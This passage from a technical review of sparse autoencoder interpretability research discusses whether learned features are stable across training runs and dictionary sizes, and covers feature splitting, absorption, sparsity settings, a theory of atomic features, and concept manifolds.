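TopK favors A less strongly than the L1 penalty does. For every point along one of A's directions, the L1 penalty is twice as large for B as for A. TopK only limits the number of active features, so B's extra feature matters only if it uses a slot needed for another feature. If ties and near-ties like this are common in real activations, TopK dictionaries should be less stable than L1 ones, and raising k should make them less stable still.

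### Ninety-six dictionaries

To see which features vary, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features, with k = 64, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Every run used the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Requiring one-to-one matches barely changed the results.

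On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In its comparison of autoencoder types, 52% of the features in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. That leaves 38% in between, although the paper describes two separate groups with relatively few features between them. For the average to be 75%, the features in between must reappear in roughly 60% of the other dictionaries on average.

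The comparison of types supports both predictions from the plane:

| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
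| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionaries rebuild activations less accurately than the TopK dictionaries for a given number of active features, but that alone doesn't explain why their features are more stable. The L1 dictionary with 91 active features explains about as much variation as the TopK dictionary with 32, but has far fewer unstable features. This matches Paulo and Belrose's ranking of the two types rather than Song and colleagues'.

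Gerasimov and colleagues also trained for much longer than Ghosh and colleagues did. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising slowly, so more training of this kind evidently won't remove all the instability. The unstable share also depends on the network and the layer. With dictionaries of 16,384 features, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

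The most useful control replaced GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were random. Few of the resulting features were stable, although a language model could still describe the features well enough to predict when they would be active. Reappearance in the real GPT-2 therefore depends on something the network learned, not just on TopK training.

### What the unstable features do

Many of the unstable features respond to the surface of the text. Typical descriptions include words that start with "Tor" and words that contain "cran". Descriptions of stable features include reflexive pronouns, or the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with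 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, without being told what the groups were.

Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four random unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still reduced the explained variation much less. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions much less when they fed the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

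Some unstable features are important. Delisle and Tan studied five models in which a single direction dominates the activations, and found that two runs shared only 5–11% of the 50 most important features, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. On GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 failed to recur. Most of these were features that different runs combine in different ways to rebuild the dominant direction. A random sample of unstable features would contain few of them, so the average effect could be low even if a few features have very large effects.

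### Do unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises as it does in the plane, with different runs finding the same region of activation space but dividing it into different features. They offer several pieces of evidence.

They first measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over, giving less weight to dimensions in which the set barely varies. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, and stable features about 80%. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for those of the original run. Finally, a simple classifier trained to identify one dictionary's unstable features by their directions worked about equally well on another dictionary.

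The unstable features evidently occupy a recognisable region, but a large one. Their effective rank is 59–65%, or 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. Many explanations besides rotation within a small subspace therefore remain possible.

The researchers designed a synthetic test to show that rotation could produce this pattern. They built each 32-dimensional activation by adding eight of 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned in place of the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the space those features spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

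Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. Four evenly spaced directions put every direction in a plane within 45° of one of them, which means a cosine of at least 0.707 and counts as a match. If each run had learned twenty directions spread around the plane, nearly all of them would have reappeared. Many must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together at a few angles. Rotation is a better explanation in larger subspaces. In ten dimensions, for example, a random direction has only about a 15% chance of matching any of twenty others.

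The data in this test also contained enough information to find the individual features. The researchers took activations where only one of the unstable features was active, subtracted what the stable features explained, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the learned features did. This wasn't a practical training method, since it used the known number of features in the plane, and putting the improved directions back into the autoencoder didn't improve its reconstructions. But it shows that an autoencoder can find a subspace and still miss the individual features in it, even when the data is sufficient to identify them.

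Gerasimov and colleagues don't say that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause. Where it is the cause, the subspace could correspond to a natural latent, and the individual features only divide up the subspace, as with the gear's speed and temperature.

### Crowded features come back more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (November 2026) found that features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, as one might if runs disagree about how to divide a subspace.

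The main test used three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features, trained on Pythia-70M with k set to 64. It compared features that reappeared in both of the other runs with features that reappeared in neither. When one feature was taken from each group, the one that reappeared was more crowded 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using activation frequency instead identified the reappearing feature 61% of the time. Combining six measurements from a single run, including crowding, raised this to 87%, so researchers could flag features that are likely to be unstable without training more dictionaries. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M did almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted to those models, and somewhat worse on GPT-2.

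To test whether crowding predicts stability only because a feature in a crowded region has more chances to match something, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the correlation with the next-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore appear to be the same features, not just nearby directions.

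Lim and colleagues see this as evidence against one version of the shared-subspace explanation, in which a crowded feature passes the threshold by matching any nearby direction. This is good evidence about stable features but weak evidence about unstable ones, which have no matches to compare. A dictionary that covers a subspace efficiently will also spread its directions out, as A does in the plane, where every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Such features would be isolated and still depend on the seed. The crowding result therefore counts against the idea that unstable features are packed close together, but it is compatible with different runs dividing a subspace differently.

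### Keeping the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to improve stability by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, estimated how often each feature reappeared, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reliable ones. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least reliable features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

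Pooling didn't make the features harder to describe. Descriptions of the pooled features scored 0.85 on average, against 0.82 for an ordinary dictionary. The pooled dictionary did slightly worse on tests of removing particular concepts. Its features were chosen because they reappear often, so their high reappearance rate is expected. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare them.

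Before the brief training, every feature in the pool had a reasonable chance of reappearing, but afterward some were much less stable. Directions that differ between runs evidently became useful during training, so a researcher who keeps only stable features may leave out part of what the activations contain, even if any particular way of dividing up that part is arbitrary.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

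Ordinary training lets a feature's encoder direction e diverge from its decoder direction d. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires that e·d = 1 for every feature.

In the simplest case, an activation consists of one feature at strength α, so h = αd, and the encoder has no offset. The reconstruction is perfect only if the feature's score, e·h = α(e·d), equals α, which requires e·d = 1. To enforce this, Brzozowski and Chung add to the encoder direction that training produces the multiple of d that makes e·d = 1. A stricter rule that makes e and d identical also reduces the number of dead features, but it worsens reconstruction.

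In ordinary dictionaries, the products clustered near 1 and near 0, and features with higher products tended to have closer matches in a second, larger dictionary. With the constraint, the share of dead features in small dictionaries fell from about 20% to almost none, and reconstruction improved. In dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, features also had closer matches in other runs throughout training.

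Part of that gain may come from having fewer dead features, since those match nothing. Aligned training should help when training fails to find the best dictionary, but not when several dictionaries are equally good. If we rotate dictionary A into dictionary B and rotate the encoder with it, every product e·d stays the same, so both dictionaries satisfy the constraint equally well.

### Anchoring features to the data

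In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each feature's decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. Using every activation would be impractical, so they grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters, averaged the cluster centres instead, and allowed small deviations from these averages. On DINOv2, an image network, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

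In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung traced this agreement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with its features at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. To test whether the restriction contributed anything, they gave ordinary TopK dictionaries the same shared start. The table shows the distance between runs, which is 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching:

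| Dictionary and starting point | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variation explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

The ordinary dictionaries with a shared start agreed most. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal dictionaries from different random starts. These moved closer together during training, but more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries.

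They conclude that researchers should measure agreement throughout training, because agreement between runs is evidence that the data constrain the solution only if the runs started far apart and converged. Their experiments were small, with one set of hyperparameters and only images of rabbits, so the restriction might still help elsewhere. However, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions from archetypal dictionaries on text.

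The criticism also doesn't apply to some of Fel and colleagues' evidence. They made collages of four objects and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, archetypal dictionaries reached 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK dictionaries. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the objects in each collage came from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%. Anchoring features to data may help find the right features even if it doesn't make independent runs converge.

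### Found or imposed?

A method can easily make runs agree without revealing anything about the network. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, provided no two directions have equal variance, because it requires them to be perpendicular and ranks them by variance. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, an older method called convex non-negative matrix factorisation scored 0.93 for stability but explained only 55% of the variation. A rule that one feature must point at 0° would make every run choose dictionary A, even if the activations were spread evenly around the plane.

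Such conventions can be useful. Measuring all longitudes from Greenwich makes maps comparable, even though Greenwich isn't a special place on the globe. A convention becomes misleading when researchers take the resulting agreement as evidence that the network itself uses those features.

Of these remedies, pooling gives the best evidence that it discovered its features, because separate runs had already learned them from different random starts. Aligned training doesn't favour any particular directions, so the extra agreement it produces probably comes from better optimisation. Most of the agreement between archetypal dictionaries seems to come from their shared starting point. Researchers could test all three methods on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for TopK. If a method's features were equally stable there, their stability wouldn't be evidence that the trained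 network had learned them.

Independent runs share a training objective, which can itself lead them to learn the same features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective. One is that no feature can be active only when some other feature is active. If a network had one direction for dogs and another for poodles, an optimal dictionary couldn't contain both as separate features, because the poodle feature would be active only when the dog feature was. Every run could then divide up dogs in the same way and still misrepresent the network. Dorrell also found that real dictionaries meet the conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail to meet them as the data become less similar to it. The features that recur across runs may therefore be optimal only for a particular collection of text.

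## Is there a right size for a dictionary?

A researcher who trains a dictionary has to choose its size as well as its seed. If a network had a fixed list of natural units, a dictionary that was too small would miss some of them. Enlarging it would add the missing units without changing the ones it already contained.

Bricken and colleagues found that enlarging a dictionary also changes the features it already had. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At 4,096 features there were three, of which one responded mainly to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. At 16,384 there were many more. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this pattern, called feature splitting, as one where the inputs that activate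 the broad feature are roughly the union of the inputs that activate the narrower ones, and the narrower features have almost no inputs in common.

Despite feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set by merging features with similar directions. If so, features would not be arbitrary, and the exact size would matter little because a smaller dictionary could be accurate but less detailed. But they also found that features at one size could both split and merge at the next, which is harder to explain if each broad feature summarises its own group of finer ones.

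### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture with dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, and they also used two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

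Leask and colleagues test completeness with SAE stitching, which relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from separate features. A researcher can add the contribution of a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and see whether the error falls. If it does, the feature is novel, because it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call the feature a reconstruction feature, because the smaller dictionary already represented its information and the sum now counts it twice.

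Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each feature by its highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary, and counted those below a threshold as novel. After looking at the data, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The gap between these thresholds suggests that the boundary between novel features and the rest is not very sharp.

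Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activates this feature, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

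When Leask and colleagues inserted reconstruction features, they replaced the similar features in the smaller dictionary with the whole matching group from the larger one, so that nothing was counted twice. They turned the dictionary of 768 features into one of 12,288 by alternately adding novel features and swapping groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, and it fell from 2.72 to 1.46 overall.

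The novel features are consistent with the existence of natural units, since a small dictionary should be missing some. The swaps are harder to reconcile with it, because they replace existing features with different ones that carry much the same information. Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that features had combined as well as split.

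Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and then a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, and then a blue square activates only one feature. As with the animal and tool words, a sparsity penalty favours the combinations.

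### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system split into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that the parts matched the original feature, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the four wrong options were random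 features, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough to identify the right one.

The parts were also similar to the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar feature from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of features in small ones, and that dictionary size should be chosen to suit the task.

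The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining 45% may be noise, but some may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. So the experiment shows that the "Einstein" direction shares components with other directions, but not that it consists entirely of them. A network could have separate directions for Einstein, science and Germany, and the dictionary's "Einstein" direction could be the sum of all three.

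### Features with unexpected gaps

Feature splitting produces several narrow features that are each easy to describe. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lower-case l. A researcher who wants to detect tokens that start with either can use both features.

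They also found a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a narrower one covers the case. Another dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on the word "short", where a feature for "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with a probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that concept to the reconstruction. Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. If the researchers first removed the part of the feature along the probe direction, deleting the rest had almost no effect.

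Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only together with another, present 25% of the time. The autoencoder merged the general feature's direction into the narrow feature's and switched the general feature off whenever the narrow one was on. Separate features would have an average total score of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Absorption lowers the total to 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27, and the reconstruction is equally good.

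Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 0.35. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. A researcher who looked only at the passages where a feature is most active would miss the cases where it wrongly stays inactive.

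Dorrell argues that an optimal L1 dictionary has to break up a hierarchy, such as dogs and poodles, whether or not the network has one, so splitting and absorption are not evidence that networks fail to represent general concepts alongside specific ones. Such a dictionary can still contain features for mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish.

Dorrell also derives that an L1 dictionary growing without limit keeps refining its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. The result would be closer to a list of the training examples than to a list of concepts. This counts against the conjecture about an unlimited dictionary, at least for autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

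### The wrong number of active features

Settings other than dictionary size can also produce combined features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines L0, the average number of features active at once. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, because lowering it simplifies the description but increases the error.

Suppose feature A is present in half the inputs that contain feature B, both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the autoencoder can activate only one feature to represent them. If it uses a pure B feature, the squared error is 1 whenever A is present, or 0.5 on average. If it mixes half of A into B, the error is 0.25 whether or not A is present. The mixed feature halves the average error, although it represents neither concept properly.

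Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of which were present at once. Dictionaries set to 11 active features recovered the true ones. At 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features, and at 18, some were mixtures but many were correct. The dictionary trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error at that sparsity would have meant rejecting the correct one.

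Features that tend not to occur together also get mixed, with a negative sign. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Starting with too few active features and raising the number during training didn't fully undo the mixing, but starting with too many and lowering it did.

Mixed features overlap, so the researchers proposed choosing the sparsity at which a dictionary's directions are closest to perpendicular. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply below roughly 200 active features, and the dictionaries also recognised labelled concepts best near that number. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100. For one Gemma layer, however, overlap stayed nearly constant over a wide range of sparsities, so the measure is more useful for ruling out bad settings than for finding the right one.

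There may not be one right number of active features for all concepts. In the earlier work on first letters, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest features from Gemma 2 2B with about 25–50 active features in the early layers and 50–100 in the later ones, well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single number can be too low for some features and too high for others.

### A theory of atomic features

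In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defended the idea that dictionaries can find a network's basic units. They start by assuming a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is a text, each a is a direction, and each z is the nonnegative strength of a feature. At most K features are present at once, and no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The features in this sum are the atomic features.

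Uniqueness theorems like Hillar and Sommer's already covered dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues extend the result to other sizes and sparsities, again assuming that the data cover every combination of K features richly enough. No dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once. The proof shows that a network's atomic features would be unique if it had them, but not that any real network does.

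Real dictionaries are probably much too small to hold every atom, so the more useful result concerns those. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m features with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal error is guaranteed to recover every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". It saves a word on most days, but to describe a tree on its own the person would also need a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become the better choice.

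The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms certain to appear grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. But it leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary will contain both general features and their more specific versions, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

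The researchers tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Using about 90 million texts, they trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, and raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. The table shows the percentage of features that reappeared, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

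| Features in the dictionary | Gemini: same size, new seed | Gemini: every larger dictionary | Nemotron: every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| 4,096 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| 32,768 | 54.5 | 48.5 | 38.9 |

About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, which is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries simply split every feature into finer ones. At 32,768 features, about half of Gemini's features lacked such a match, but changing only the seed changed almost as many. The effect of size is clearest in the smallest dictionary, where features were very stable across seeds but about 40% had no match in at least one larger dictionary.

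The result depends partly on sparsity. When the researchers retrained Gemini's dictionary of 4,096 features with 128 active features instead of 32, the share of features that survived fell from 73% to 59%.

The second prediction was also fairly accurate. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while the directions from principal component analysis had a median overlap of 1%. Features that appeared often in both collections were much more likely to be shared.

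Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of each hierarchy, features matched the labels best, on average, at a dictionary size of 65,536 or 131,072. The feature for words that start with "a" behaved as predicted. At a size of 512, it was active for 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 that fell to 24%, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead, and at 131,072 it was back to 95%.

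They explain this with pets. A dictionary with room for one feature for cats and dogs learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", mixtures they call molecules, and no feature is active for both animals. With room for three, it can learn pet, cat and dog separately.

But the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were given 128 active features. Splitting here seems to come mostly from allowing too few active features, not from the dictionary's size. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues decomposed averaged only 35 to 44 active features at every size, so "Einstein" may be a combination of features that a less sparse dictionary would have separated.

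The two papers also decompose features in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues rebuilt the features of a large dictionary from a small set. Peng and colleagues started with a feature from their 4,096-feature dictionary, which responded to "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and rebuilt it almost exactly from 17 features of their largest dictionary. If each set of features can be approximated from the other, decomposition alone can't show which is more basic. Retraining Leask and colleagues' dictionaries with more active features would be a better test. If the atomic theory is right, "Einstein" should then have much less in common with the features for other scientists.

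Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never keeps both a general feature and a strictly narrower one applies to the L1 objective, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which concerns TopK. TopK has no penalty on the total score, so once enough features can be active, a dictionary can keep "pet" and "cat" separate without being penalized. This complicates Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that L1 dictionaries are more stable across seeds than TopK ones, because L1 may produce more agreement partly by ruling out hierarchies.

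Even in the atomic theory, a nested concept has no unique direction. If "cat" is present only when "pet" is, then for any λ of zero or more

z_pet a_pet + z_cat a_cat = (z_pet + λ z_cat) a_pet + z_cat (a_cat − λ a_pet)

Both sides have the same features active on the same texts, but different directions for "cat". If the original directions are perpendicular and have length 1, setting λ to 2 gives a "cat" direction whose cosine with the original is only 0.45. Two dictionaries could therefore have "cat" features that are active on exactly the same texts and still fail a test that compares directions.

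The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet tested these predictions on the residual stream of a language model, which, unlike an embedding model, is trained to predict the next token. The features of the largest dictionary are also only stand-ins for atoms, since a dictionary ten times larger might split them too.

### Could the hierarchy itself be natural?

Splitting looks less damaging if concepts are nested. Food includes potatoes, and potatoes include hash browns. "Food" is not arbitrary just because "potato" is more specific, and there is no reason to pick one of them as the right size. A small dictionary and a large one could likewise both describe parts of the same natural hierarchy.

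The theory of natural latents gives this reply some support, because a variable is natural only over a chosen set of observables. For example, the chapters of a cookbook have food in common, while the recipes in its potato chapter also have potatoes in common. Condensation builds this in by giving each concept its own scope. But the reply explains nothing if any pattern of splitting counts as a hierarchy, so it needs a test that it could fail.

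One such test is whether dictionaries represent real families of concepts differently from made-up ones. *HiPACE* (2026) models the choice between one shared direction for a family, such as fruit, and separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. It tests the model on families from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and compares them with groups of randomly chosen siblings. If random groups did as well as real ones, the apparent hierarchy would come from the method.

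Researchers also need a good criterion for calling one feature the parent of another. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. They required the parent to be active on at least about 70% of the child's texts, and at least five times as often there as in general. Without the second condition, a feature that is active on nearly everything would count as a parent of nearly everything. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues add a condition on reconstruction, and that they argue a parent being active whenever its child is doesn't establish a hierarchy of meaning.

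Some splits don't form a hierarchy. Colours and shapes make a grid, where "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues found more than one hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and each belongs equally under "the" and its context. With enough active features, a grid should separate into two short lists, one for each kind of property. A hierarchy such as "food" and "potato" should keep its levels, because every potato is food.

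The most direct test would be whether independent runs divide a concept in the same way. Base64 could be a natural concept even if its division into letters, digits and encoded text is an accident of one run. Peng and colleagues took their parent–child pairs from a single dictionary, so they don't know whether another seed would produce the same links. A researcher could train several large dictionaries, match features by the texts that activate them, and count how often both a parent and its children reappear with the same links. Shuffling the links within each dictionary would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

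## Could the natural unit be something other than a direction?

Every stability test so far has compared directions. If a network stores some concepts in another form, a dictionary can only break them into pieces, and those pieces might change from run to run even when the network has a single definite concept. Researchers have proposed at least three other units: curved shapes in activation space, sets of probabilities, and parts of the network's weights.

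### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. He considers the weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, well supported. But he points out that finding more such directions does little to support the strong version, that networks represent all or nearly all features this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith calls the combination of this assumption and the strong version the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a large enough list of labelled features would completely describe a network.

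One of his objections concerns variables that matter only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, nobody would recognise it by reading the passages that activate it.

He also doubts that networks need a direction for everything they know. A chess program can move its knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, none of which explicitly represents how knights move. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If using any piece of knowledge required an explicit representation of it, using that representation would require another one, and so on forever. A feature for Arabic text also doesn't explain how a network recognises Arabic. The network might check only the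 alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar.

These arguments are about what networks could do, and they don't show how often networks do it. Smith has since written that he should have been more confident and said outright that the hypothesis is wrong.

Even a concept that has a direction may not be one of the parts that make up an activation. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" vector and a "square" vector, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The dot product of an activation with this sum is 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 would detect blue squares perfectly, although the activation has no separate "blue square" component.

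### Circles, curves and surfaces

Days of the week, which language models represent in a circle, are the standard example of a concept that isn't a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they changed only one value in a template, such as a temperature or an age, and plotted the resulting activations using principal component analysis. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. The researchers call these curved, low-dimensional structures manifolds, though they admit that they are partly just hoping the word applies.

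A curve alone is weak evidence, because anything that changes gradually with one quantity will trace some curve. Interventions are better evidence. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation smoothly from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives a simpler example. A network learned to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley, and its activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly across the valley, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump.

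Bhalla and colleagues replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a position on one manifold, such as a particular day or colour, and each f places that manifold in activation space. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. The researchers reason with this model but don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

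A dictionary can rebuild a manifold in three ways. Suppose a concept's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1:

- Compact capture: a few shared features rebuild every point. Three features 120 degrees apart can do this exactly, like dictionary A in the earlier example of a plane.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own small part of the circle. If only one feature can be active, seven evenly spaced features leave an average squared error of about 6%, and 24 features leave about 0.6%.
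- Dilution: many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group of them is enough for the whole circle.

The formal definition of capture requires a fixed group of features, no more numerous than the dimensions of the flat space containing the manifold, to rebuild every point to within a chosen error. (A circle centred on zero needs one extra feature, because scores can't be negative.)

To see when each of these happens, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, six versions each of eight kinds, including spheres, doughnuts and helices. They then trained TopK dictionaries of 512 features on them. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four features were active at once. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

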